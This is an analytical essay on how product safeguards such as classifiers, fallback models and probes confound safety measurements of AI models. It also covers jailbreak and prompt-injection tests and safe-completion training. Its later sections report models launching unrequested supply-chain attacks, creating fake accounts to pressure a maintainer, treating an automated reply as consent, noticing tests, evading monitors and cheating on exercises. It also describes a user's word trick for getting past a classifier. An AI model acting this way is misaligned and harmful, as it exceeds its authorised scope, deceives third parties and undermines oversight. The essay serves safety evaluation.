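Easy scenarios can't explain why no attack succeeded when Fable 5.1 answered directly. The same attacker beat Opus 4.8 in 38 of the 40 scenarios, and the other two had at most 400 attempts between them. If each request was one attempt, as the totals suggest, at least 2,400 of Fable 5.1's direct answers came from those 38 scenarios. The classifier may still have left Fable 5.1 with the weaker attempts within each scenario, but it would have had to sort them remarkably well for none to succeed.

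The fallback therefore probably made Fable 5.1's results worse. We can't say by how much, partly because Shade learned its methods on earlier Claude models, and an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might do better. Anthropic could measure the fallback's effect by running the same attempts on these weights with the fallback off.

The results for the stronger attacker also show how a fallback can confuse a comparison between two generations of a model. The last column of the next table is the success rate with probes divided by the rate without them.

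| Model | Attack success without probes | Attack success with probes | Share the probes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the attack success rate without probes fell by 30 points. Anthropic attributes the drop almost entirely to the fallback. Some of it may still be due to the model, since attacks also succeeded against Fable 5 itself and none did against Fable 5.1. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests Fable 5 answered directly in this test, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from each.

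The share of attacks that the probes missed ranged from 20% to 81% across models. Sonnet 5 was the hardest to attack without probes but gained the least from them. The attacks that succeed against Sonnet 5 may be the hardest to recognise. Its probes may also be worse than the other models' probes, since each model needs its own.

### Fallback in other tests

Anthropic's test of browser agents shows a similar pattern. Across 110 environments with ten attempts in each, attacks succeeded 29 times without the additional safeguards. We can estimate each model's results from the percentages Anthropic reports.

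| Model in use | Approximate attempts | Successful attacks | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 throughout | 920 | 8 | 0.9% |
| After fallback to Opus 4.8 | 120 | 20 | 17% |
| After fallback to Opus 5 | 55 | 1 | 2% |

Opus 4.8 took over in about one in nine attempts and accounted for more than two thirds of the successes. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic first developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, so they would work better on a close relative like Opus 4.8. The classifier again determined which model handled each attempt, so these rates aren't a fair comparison of the models.

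No attack succeeded in any of the 110 environments when the product had all of its browser safeguards on, including a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The fallback's weakness therefore had no measurable effect on the fully protected product.

Gray Swan built its benchmark from 1,804 prompt injections that people had written for public competitions and that worked on several models. Attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that fell back to Opus 4.8 and 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 served directly. Anthropic concludes that fallbacks "do not degrade robustness" on this benchmark.

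Those two percentages come from only five successful attacks, one in 1,653 runs and four in 5,471. Because the rate for Opus 4.8 is based on a single success, the true rate could easily be several times higher. The results for Fable 5 are more informative because attacks on it succeeded more often. Attacks succeeded in 1.13% of runs with the fallback and 1.43% without it, so the fallback again made little difference.

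The comparison is also weak because the two models handled different mixes of runs. About half of Fable 5.1's coding runs fell back to Opus 4.8, compared with fewer than 10% of the runs in which it used other tools or controlled a computer screen. Most of the successful attacks came from screen control, so Fable 5.1 handled most of the runs where attacks worked best, while Opus 4.8 got mainly coding runs, where attacks rarely worked. If both models still have the same overall rate of successful attacks, Fable 5.1 may well be harder to attack. A fair comparison would look at coding and screen control separately.

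The benchmark and Shade probably also give different results because their attacks were made differently. The benchmark uses fixed attacks that people wrote for competitions targeting models outside Anthropic's comparison. Shade had practised on earlier Claude models, so its attacks stood to benefit more when the classifier passed them to one of those models.

Fable 5.1, with every classifier and its fallbacks, scored slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's behavioural audit, a test of a model's general conduct. In the audit, other AI models hold conversations with the tested model, which is scored on behaviour such as deceiving users or cooperating with misuse. Fable 5.1 scored worse because the fallback models sometimes agreed to requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

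The two versions also differed in their cybersecurity classifiers, which Mythos 5.1 lacked in this audit. Its other classifiers blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to a fallback model. The missing classifiers made Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing to help with forbidden cyberattacks, while the fallback made Fable 5.1 slightly worse on several other measures. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1's regressions minor and points out that the fallback models are less capable of giving dangerous help. A company might reasonably accept a few more harmful replies from a weaker model in exchange for fewer from a stronger one, but an audit that mainly scores willingness would count that as a worse result.

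### Downloadable weights and a hosted service

Only Anthropic can remove the classifiers from Fable, because it runs the model on its own servers. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model without filters. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes the model. DeepSeek also offers R1 as a hosted service with what it calls a risk control system.

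A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains how the system works. After each round of conversation, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and the reply to another DeepSeek model, V3, along with 11 safety rules. If V3 decides that the reply breaks any of them, the service can retract the exchange. The keyword list reduces how often V3 has to run, but a harmful question that contains none of the keywords never reaches V3.

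DeepSeek tested R1 and V3 with and without this system on 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-4o sorted the replies into unsafe answers, rejections, and safe answers that acknowledged the risks. The last column of the table is 100% minus the sum of the first two results.

| System | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
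| V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 74.3% |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 25.4% | 69.3% |
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |

Someone who downloads R1 and adds no filter would get about 282 unsafe replies to these questions, while a user of the hosted service would get about 95. The filter removed two thirds of the unsafe replies, but it also raised rejections by 21.7 percentage points. Unsafe replies fell by 16.7 points and safe replies by 5, so almost a quarter of the extra rejections replaced safe replies.

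This is one of the few published cases with all four of the measurements needed to separate the model's effect from the filter's. Suppose a business replaced V3 without a filter by R1 with one. Its unsafe rate would fall from 17.6% to 8.5%, even though R1 is the less safe model. If we count the model change first, it raises the rate by 7.6 percentage points and the filter then lowers it by 16.7. If we count the filter first, it lowers the rate by 12.3 points and the model change then raises it by 3.2. On average, the filter lowers the rate by 14.5 points and the model change raises it by 5.4.

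On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the filter hid even more of the difference between the models. Without risk control, R1 scored 35.0% and V3 scored 67.0% (higher is safer). With it, they scored 89.3% and 96.0%, so the gap shrank from 32 points to less than 7. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes R1's poor result largely to requests involving copyright, such as those for the lyrics of a famous song. The 35.0% is therefore weak evidence of how R1 handles requests that could get someone hurt.

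DeepSeek reports only one R1 score for each of the other five public benchmarks in the comparison. It gives R1 an average of 95.0% with risk control and 85.9% without, but it used the same five scores in both averages. The whole difference therefore comes from HarmBench, and the averages don't show how much the filter would change the other five scores.

DeepSeek reports other companies' results as the combined effect of the model and any external filters, so only R1's results with risk control are at all comparable with them. On the 1,120 questions, risk control brought R1's rate of unsafe replies down to 8.5%, slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 10.7%. But R1 with risk control rejected 27.3% of the questions, compared with only 3.6% for Claude.

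DeepSeek recommends that developers who use R1 in a service build a similar system, but they don't have to. Its tests show roughly how much safety they would lose without one. Because Anthropic hosts Fable 5, it could respond to a newly discovered attack by adding a classifier for every user at once, whereas DeepSeek can't add one to copies of R1 that other people run.

### What else can differ between two versions

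Real releases show things that laboratory tests don't, such as how often a filter interrupts ordinary work and how a company changes its settings when users or governments complain. In laboratory tests, researchers choose the filter's threshold and the prompts themselves. In the Shade test, the classifier sent 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to the older model, while Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of real sessions. Ordinary users therefore get the older model far less often than the test suggests. Victims of an attack might get it more often than other users, because the injected text can itself trigger the classifier.

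Two products with the same weights can also differ in ways unrelated to filters. In part of the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic labels the API results "Mythos 5.1" and the claude.ai results "Fable 5.1", although only the system prompt differed. A reader who knows that the two products have different safeguards could easily credit the classifiers with an improvement that came from the system prompt.

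Some gaps are due to chance. In Anthropic's test of long conversations about elections, Fable 5 scored 88% on the API and Mythos 5 scored 93%, although both have the same weights. The 5-point gap is within the margins of error, so a gap of similar size between two different models may not reflect a real difference between them.

Measured safety also depends on settings. Under the stronger Shade attacker, without probes, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 19.47% of the time with thinking on and 40.30% with it off. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had in fact run with thinking on, after a default setting changed. Without risk control, R1's HarmBench score rose from 35.0% to 58.0% when DeepSeek hid the reasoning, probably because some of the harmful material appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

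Finally, the products have different users. Anthropic vets the organisations that use Mythos, while anyone can sign up for Fable. If Mythos users caused fewer incidents per session, the vetting could explain it, even if Fable's classifiers were preventing a lot of harm. To separate the effects of vetting and classifiers, Anthropic would have to give similar users different safeguards, which would mean removing protections from some members of the public.

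## Outside tests of products whose safeguards are only partly visible

Because Anthropic runs the servers, it could work out that an older model had answered 95% of the requests in its prompt injection test. Most people who test AI assistants see only the response to their prompt and have to guess which part of the product caused it.

| What the tester gets | Likely cause | What the tester still doesn't know |
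|---|---|---|
| A refusal in the model's own words | Training | Whether an added instruction led to it |
| A block code | A filter | What the model would have replied |
| A reply that appears and then vanishes | An output filter | How many users read it first |
| A notice that another model is answering | A fallback | What the first model would have replied |
| An ordinary reply | The model | Whether a hidden safeguard changed it |

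A refusal in the model's own words can mislead testers about the model's disposition, even though it seems to be the best evidence of it. After a classifier flags a message to Claude, for example, Anthropic's software may add instructions to the system prompt that the tester never sees.

Testing can also change the product. OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra stricter with users it has flagged as high-risk, and someone who sends thousands of requests for malware to test the model looks a lot like one. If OpenAI flags the account halfway through, the second half of the test measures a stricter product than the first. The tester would notice only that Astra had started refusing more. Sending the prompts in random order and repeating some early ones at the end would help reveal the change.

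### Telling a block from a refusal

A tester who uses a model through an API gets more information than one who uses a chat window. If Microsoft's classifiers on Azure block the prompt, the API returns an error with status code 400. If they block the reply, the API returns status code 200, which normally means success, but lists "content_filter" as the reason the reply ended. A refusal by the model comes back as an ordinary reply, with neither signal. A tester who records these signals can therefore count blocked prompts, blocked replies and refusals separately.

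Azure's asynchronous filter checks text while the user is receiving it, and Microsoft guarantees a signal only within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. A tester could therefore record a paragraph of harmful instructions followed by a block. Such a case is awkward because the filter worked, but the user may already have the instructions he wanted.

Gemini's API similarly fills in a field called blockReason when it blocks a prompt, and gives a safety-related finish reason when it blocks a reply. These reasons can be vague. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists one code for prohibited content, which is usually child sexual abuse material, one for an unspecified reason, and one called OTHER. Under OTHER, it notes that the service doesn't support every language. Someone who counts every blocked prompt as a safety success may therefore include prompts that the service couldn't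 handle.

Turning off Gemini's adjustable filters doesn't give a model-only score either, because Google's built-in protections stay on. They cover severe harms, including cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, where outsiders especially want to know what the model does on its own.

### The same score for different products

A benchmark that checks only whether harmful text came back counts both filter blocks and model refusals as safe. In an invented example, a tester sends 1,000 harmful prompts to each of two products.

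| Result | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | 900 | 500 |
| A filter blocks the prompt | 50 | 450 |
| The user gets a harmful reply | 50 | 50 |
| Counted as safe | 95% | 95% |

The products are equally safe for someone who uses them as sold, but their models may be very different. Nobody knows what either model would have written in response to the blocked prompts, so the tester can give only a range for each model's own harm rate:

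share of harmful replies ≤ model's harm rate ≤ share of harmful replies + share of blocked prompts

The range is 5% to 10% for product A and 5% to 50% for product B. An outside test can reveal less about the model when the product relies more on its filter.

A tester might instead treat the blocked prompts as failed requests and drop them. Product A's harm rate is then 50 out of 950, or 5.3%, and product B's is 50 out of 550, or 9.1%. Product B looks much worse, although its users got the same number of harmful replies. Publishing all three counts avoids both problems. Zhang and colleagues could do this in their WildGuard experiment because their guard always refused with the same sentence, but a commercial provider's blocks may be harder to recognize.

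### Two puzzles from 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023. Kevin Roose, a columnist for the *New York Times*, talked to it for about two hours, during which it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. It also wrote a list of destructive things it might do, but the list then vanished and a bland apology replaced it. Apparently, the model had written something its developers didn't want, and a filter had removed it only after Roose had seen it for a few seconds.

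The day after Roose published his column, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day, saying that very long sessions could confuse the model. The limit was a rule outside the model, so Microsoft could impose it without retraining. It ended conversations before the point where Roose's had gone wrong.

Testing Bing with single questions before and after the conversation limit changed wouldn't have measured the limit's effect, and testers could no longer find out whether the model still behaved strangely after an hour of conversation. Microsoft announced the change to the limit, but it may also have changed the model or its instructions that week, and testers couldn't rule that out from the product's behaviour.

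In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. They asked each version 100 sensitive questions it was not supposed to answer, then asked them again using a well-known jailbreak.

| Share of questions answered | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% |
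| GPT-4 with jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 with jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

Chen and his colleagues suggested that OpenAI had probably given GPT-4 a stronger "safety layer", which could mean new training or a new filter. New training seems more likely, because the team used dated versions of the models through the API, where OpenAI offered moderation as a separate service that developers could choose to call. GPT-3.5 also answered more of the plain questions in June than in March, which a new filter shared by both models would not easily explain.

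In March GPT-4 often explained why it wouldn't answer, but by June it tended to apologise in a single sentence. A short, uniform apology could be a filter's standard message or the output of a model trained on short refusals, so the wording doesn't show which produced it. OpenAI could have settled the question by saying which model and filters were running in each month.

### Benchmarks that say what they tested

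The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, partly addresses this problem by listing "AI systems" separately from "bare models", which come without the usual production guardrails. It sends prompts in 12 categories of harm, and its grades depend on how often a model breaks the rules compared with a reference system. "Very good" means less than half as often, and "good" means between half and one and a half times as often.

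In the first results, from December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, were both rated very good, while OpenAI's GPT-4o was rated good. MLCommons listed Gemma as a bare model, so its grade can't be credited to a filter. Claude's grade covers the model and any safeguards Anthropic was running, and their effects can't be separated because the list had no bare Claude for comparison. The grades are also so broad that a company could halve its harm rate with a new filter and still get the same grade.

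Comparisons between companies have a similar weakness when the safeguards are unknown. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic notes that rival models in Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark ran on public endpoints, which may include extra safeguards. If they do, a rival's low attack success rate partly reflects its provider's filters. Anthropic knows which safeguards were used with its own models, but neither Anthropic nor a reader can tell how robust the rivals' models are on their own.

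### A safeguard that users weren't supposed to notice

Anthropic briefly planned a safeguard for Fable 5 that would have given testers no visible sign, such as a block code, to record. According to page 13 of the system card, published with the model in June 2026, Anthropic would make Fable less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, and users would not see this happening. Understanding AI reported that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and that critics worried it would interfere with academic benchmarking.

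In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's plan for handling flagged requests. They would stay with Fable 5 instead of going to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic would weaken the replies by rewriting the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that shift the model's internal states in a chosen direction), or fine-tuning a small number of weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

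A university researcher who asked Fable 5 that week to speed up the training of a language model could have received mediocre code from the model she had chosen, with no error or notice. She might reasonably have concluded that Fable 5 was bad at this kind of work, or that Anthropic had trained it to hold back. Either way, she would have attributed to the model's weights something that another part of the product had caused. A hidden safeguard that acts on the same kind of request every time produces a consistent pattern in the replies, just as a disposition of the model does.

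General testing would probably have missed it. If 0.03% of requests are affected, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 74% chance of containing none. In a benchmark devoted to training language models, by contrast, nearly every request might have been affected.

The researcher could have looked for the safeguard by giving Fable 5 pairs of equally difficult tasks, one about training a language model and the other about, say, training a weather model. Much worse results on the language-model tasks would have suggested a safeguard, but the model might also just be less capable in that area, or its ordinary training might have made its answers there more guarded. Separating these explanations would require running the same weights with the safeguard off, which only Anthropic could do.

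Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic said it had originally chosen a hidden safeguard because people can probe a visible one to find its limits. A visible safeguard therefore has to be broader than a hidden one, it said, which means more false alarms.

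The argument has some force, because a notice that lets an honest tester see when a classifier fired lets an attacker see it too. After the change, thezvi reports, one user claimed that he could keep Fable working on his research by never using the word "improve" and mentioning safety every six words. He may well have been joking, but the method is real. Still, thezvi thinks the hidden version was worse, because people who were never affected would start to suspect it whenever a reply about machine learning looked odd. Published test results would also be in doubt, since a tester who found a weakness couldn't be sure that it came from the model.

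### How long the safeguards hold

Some outsiders get better access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new models, often before release. It can switch off some safeguards by agreement with the developers, which lets it measure a model's capabilities separately from the strength of its protections.

In its first report on trends, in December 2025, AISI said the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The testers still got around the safeguards of every system they tested, and the strength of those safeguards varied widely.

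Those hours measure the whole product, so they don't show whether the later models had learned to refuse more attacks or the companies had added better filters. Anthropic's experiments with constitutional classifiers suggest that filters account for much of the improvement, since the model alone stopped only 14% of the attacks in the automated test. But those experiments covered only one company and mostly one subject.

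It isn't clear that the time has kept rising. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In April, AISI's testers needed about six hours to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Digital Today. That is not a clear increase from the earlier "several hours", but one model is a small sample, and the testers have presumably become more skilled.

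An attacker who jailbreaks a model can now do more with it than before. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December 2026 test in which models with their safeguards disabled attacked a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

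The network had no human defenders, and a badly configured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended, so the result doesn't mean that they could break into any well-defended company. The test measured what the models can do if safeguards don't stop them, not how often the public versions would agree to try. If the safeguards miss the same share of attacks as before, each missed attack could now do more damage.

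### An attack that nobody requested

The tests described so far mostly concern harm that a user asks for. In July 2026, AISI encountered a different kind while testing seven models on simulated networks, in 122 runs by its own count. It had told the models to break in and retrieve a piece of data, and had given them real internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, AISI had also switched off the cyber classifiers on OpenAI's model to measure its underlying ability.

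In one run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to reach its target through a real open-source project run by a stranger. Without being asked to, it submitted malicious code to the project, then created fake accounts to pressure him into accepting it. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that the target relies on. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with internet access and no classifiers would start attacking real targets.

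AISI then built a test to measure how often models do this. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, each run five times. Each scenario gives the tested model a hacking exercise, a list of the networks it may attack, and a summary of many earlier attempts that all failed. The internet seems to be available, but another language model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulates the result of every command, so nothing the tested model does can reach a real person.

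GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which gives the figures as 29.2% and 6.3%, describes these attacks as completed, but AISI also counted attempts that the project's fictional maintainer rejected. Many other runs stalled because the model couldn't solve a simulated CAPTCHA, so the rates might have been higher with more time.

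These results are for the models, since AISI had turned off the cyber classifiers. They also depend heavily on the instructions. On the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", Astra did so in 4 of 49, without any filter or retraining. That is still a lot for a model that has just been told not to.

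Astra asked for permission first in 82% of the runs on those ten scenarios. Each time it got the same automatic reply, which told it to go on and use its best judgement. In 44% of the runs it treated this reply as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. The two older models never asked, so some of the gap between them and Astra may come from replies that only Astra received, although treating an automatic message as consent is itself a fault.

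OpenAI, by contrast, reports that in its own tests Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Its results and AISI's could both be right. Most coding tasks give a model no reason to attack a stranger's project, while in AISI's scenarios every permitted route has failed. OpenAI's figure is probably more relevant to a company that uses Astra for ordinary programming, and AISI's to one that uses it for security testing.

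### When the model suspects a test

The biggest reason to doubt AISI's result is that Astra often realised its surroundings were fake, and a model that believes no one can be hurt may do things it wouldn't do otherwise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran the same test on eight models in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). In 89% of Astra's runs, it stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated.

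That doesn't fully excuse it. The attacks were outside the permitted scope whether or not the targets were real, and some of Astra's evidence was wrong. It once decided that a 64-character string was fake because it thought the string was one character short.

With classifiers off, the results for all eight models look at first like strong evidence about training. The table lists each company's models from oldest to newest.

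| Company | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The rate fell from 60% with Mythos 5 to almost zero with Mythos 5.1. The scenarios were the same and no cyber classifier was running, so the difference must come from the models. A plausible explanation is that Anthropic fixed the problem in training.

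Järviniemi and colleagues don't think we can be confident of that. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models did this much more often, and models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. The newer models may have become better behaved, better at noticing tests, or both. A tester who switches off every filter can observe the model directly, but the model may still behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

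GPT-5.5's score of zero is also less reassuring because, when it held back, the model mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did the same, whereas Opus 5 and the newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A model that refrains because it can't create an email account may attack once it can, so a low score can partly reflect a lack of skill.

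### Would filters built for misuse have stopped it?

Developers built most of their filters to stop people from misusing a model. In its plans for Astra, OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate dangers. But a cyber classifier might catch both, because it classifies text, and malicious code looks much the same whether the idea came from the user or the model. Souly and colleagues think that OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of what they saw.

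This is plausible, partly because every scenario starts with an order to hack something. A strict classifier might well stop the exercise there, as Anthropic's did in nearly all of its coding-agent tests, before the model could attempt an unrequested attack. That would prevent the attack, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier can recognise one in the middle of permitted work.

Several steps of such an attack don't look like hacking. Astra opened accounts under false names, submitted harmless improvements to a project before submitting malicious code, and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. A filter that looks for exploits could easily miss these steps and catch only the malicious code, if it caught anything, after the model had already deceived people.

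The filters are also likely to be weakest for the users who most need them. People who give a model long, difficult hacking tasks are often security professionals, and Anthropic gives vetted security organisations Mythos without the cyber classifiers. The 60% for Mythos 5 therefore applies to something fairly close to a product that customers use, though the test scenarios were chosen to provoke attacks.

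Fable 5 has the same weights, but its classifiers would probably have passed the task to Opus 4.8. If they had done so from the start of every run, the rate of attempted attacks would have been about 8% instead of 60%, even though the classifiers were designed for something else. The true rate for Opus 4.8 may be higher, because it often ran out of context before it could finish.

A misuse filter would help little against other unrequested conduct. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating on its cyber exercises had tried to cheat, for example by taking a forbidden shortcut to the answer. A copied answer is not the kind of dangerous content that such a filter is designed to detect.

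OpenAI has added a separate monitor to guard against this kind of behaviour. In the public version of Astra, it checks for misaligned actions whenever the model uses tools. Such monitors often rely on the model's written reasoning, which is a weakness. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating thoughts, and that it can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to.

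A model may also mislead a monitor without any such instruction. Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded that its victim was part of the exercise, for instance because his project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers have such files. When Järviniemi and colleagues edited the model's notes to make clear that he was a real person, it often acknowledged this if asked directly but continued attacking him. After a similar incident, Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

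AISI could measure what the safeguards add by running the same 100 scenarios with OpenAI's classifiers and monitor switched on, and recording the step at which each attack stopped. If the product blocked an attack at the first command, that would show only that it refuses hacking exercises. Blocking at the first fake account would be much better evidence that the product can stop a model from doing something nobody asked for.

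## Safeguards that are partly the model

We can test whether a behaviour belongs to a model by removing every other part of the product and checking whether the behaviour remains. If an assistant that refuses to write messages for a bully still refuses without its system prompt, filters or fallback, the refusal comes from the model; otherwise, another part of the product was responsible.

The test is harder to apply to classifiers that a company uses only in training, and to activation probes, system prompts and fallbacks. Each of these combines the model with something outside it, so removing the outside part doesn't always show how much the model contributed.

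### Classifiers that train the model

OpenAI used an automatic grader, called a rule-based reward model, to train GPT-4 in 2023. The grader was GPT-4 itself, used as a classifier. It received a reply and a written rubric, and sorted the reply into types such as a proper refusal or an answer with forbidden content. The model in training earned a reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones.

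OpenAI could have used the same classifier as an output filter, which would have checked every reply before the user saw it. A grader runs only during training, where its rewards change the model's weights. The released system doesn't include the grader, so whatever the model learned from it passes the removal test.

OpenAI moved away from rewarding refusals when it trained GPT-5, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why. The researchers gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. It fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise but refused the blunter one. o3 had been trained to judge the user's apparent intent, which a user can disguise, rather than the content of its reply.

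Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI puts its safety policy into the prompt, tells a model to consult it, and records the model's reasoning and answer. Another model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains a new model on the remaining ones with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The new model learns to answer fully, answer only in general terms, or refuse and suggest alternatives.

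In the second stage, two reward models score each final reply from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and the reward is their product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer alternative. With invented scores, three replies to the firework question might earn these rewards:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
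|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with advice on licensed displays | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A reply that seriously breaks the policy gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets little, so training encourages the model to offer safe help instead.

### What safe-completion training changed

Yuan and colleagues compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. An automatic grader judged four replies to each prompt. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

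The two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new reward. OpenAI therefore trained a second pair of models that differed only in their safety training. In that pair, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer but left safety on malicious prompts about the same. Either the method works better in stronger models, as Yuan and colleagues suggest, or much of GPT-5's 10-point gain on malicious prompts came from something else.

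The clearest gain in the controlled pair was in helpfulness. The average helpfulness score for safe replies to malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, because the model offered warnings and alternatives where the other only refused.

Human reviewers also compared both pairs on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They used their own judgment of what was safe, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

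| Pair | Judged safe, refusal training | Judged safe, safe-completion | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The gains in safety are modest, but the unsafe replies also became milder, which a count of them would not show. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the automatic grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A blocking filter can remove a reply but can't make it milder, so this change is good evidence that the model itself behaves differently.

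### Whether a learned judgment is a disposition

Under the removal test, GPT-5's caution counts as the model's own, even though reward models helped produce it during training. Those reward models don't run when someone uses the product, and the caution remains without them.

When a classifier grades a model's outputs during training, the model can learn the classifier's mistakes, because training rewards whatever the classifier scores highly. An early version of OpenAI's moderation classifier rated the phrase "black women." as hateful. A company can fix a mistake like that in a filter by replacing the filter. If OpenAI had used that version as a grader, the model might have learned to avoid harmless discussion of black women, and fixing that would have required more training.

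The model may also learn a narrower rule than the grader applies. o3 reasoned about OpenAI's safety policy when it refused the blunt version of the firework question, but it didn't recognise the same problem in the other wording. A high score from the original grader therefore isn't enough to call a learned judgment a disposition, and testers also have to check it on many wordings.

Training against a classifier should also make that classifier less useful as a filter. If the model has learned to avoid replies the classifier would block, the harmful replies that remain will mostly be ones the classifier misses. A company that used one classifier for both purposes might switch off the filter after release, see almost no change, and conclude that the classifier had never mattered, even though training against it had made the model safer.

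### Probes depend on what the model represents

A block by an activation probe fails the removal test because switching off the probe leaves the model's weights unchanged and the blocked replies return. But the probe can detect only information that is in the model's internal states, so its success depends partly on the model.

Khatri and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, without changing the model's weights. The probe reads the 4,096 numbers in the model's final layer at the last token of the prompt. It has 12.6 million weights, about 0.16% as many as the model. On AEGIS 2.0, a public set of labelled prompts, the probe's F1 score was 83.5, compared with 81.9 for WildGuard, a separate guard model with 7 billion weights.

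Such results show that the model's internal states contain enough information for a trained classifier to separate most harmful prompts from harmless ones. Khatri and colleagues take them as evidence that the model already knows when a prompt is harmful, but the results don't establish that, because the classifier has six layers and can work out some of the distinction itself. Its best score, 99.1 on a dataset called WildJailbreak, covers only plain requests because the team left out the dataset's jailbreaks. The team also tested only one model.

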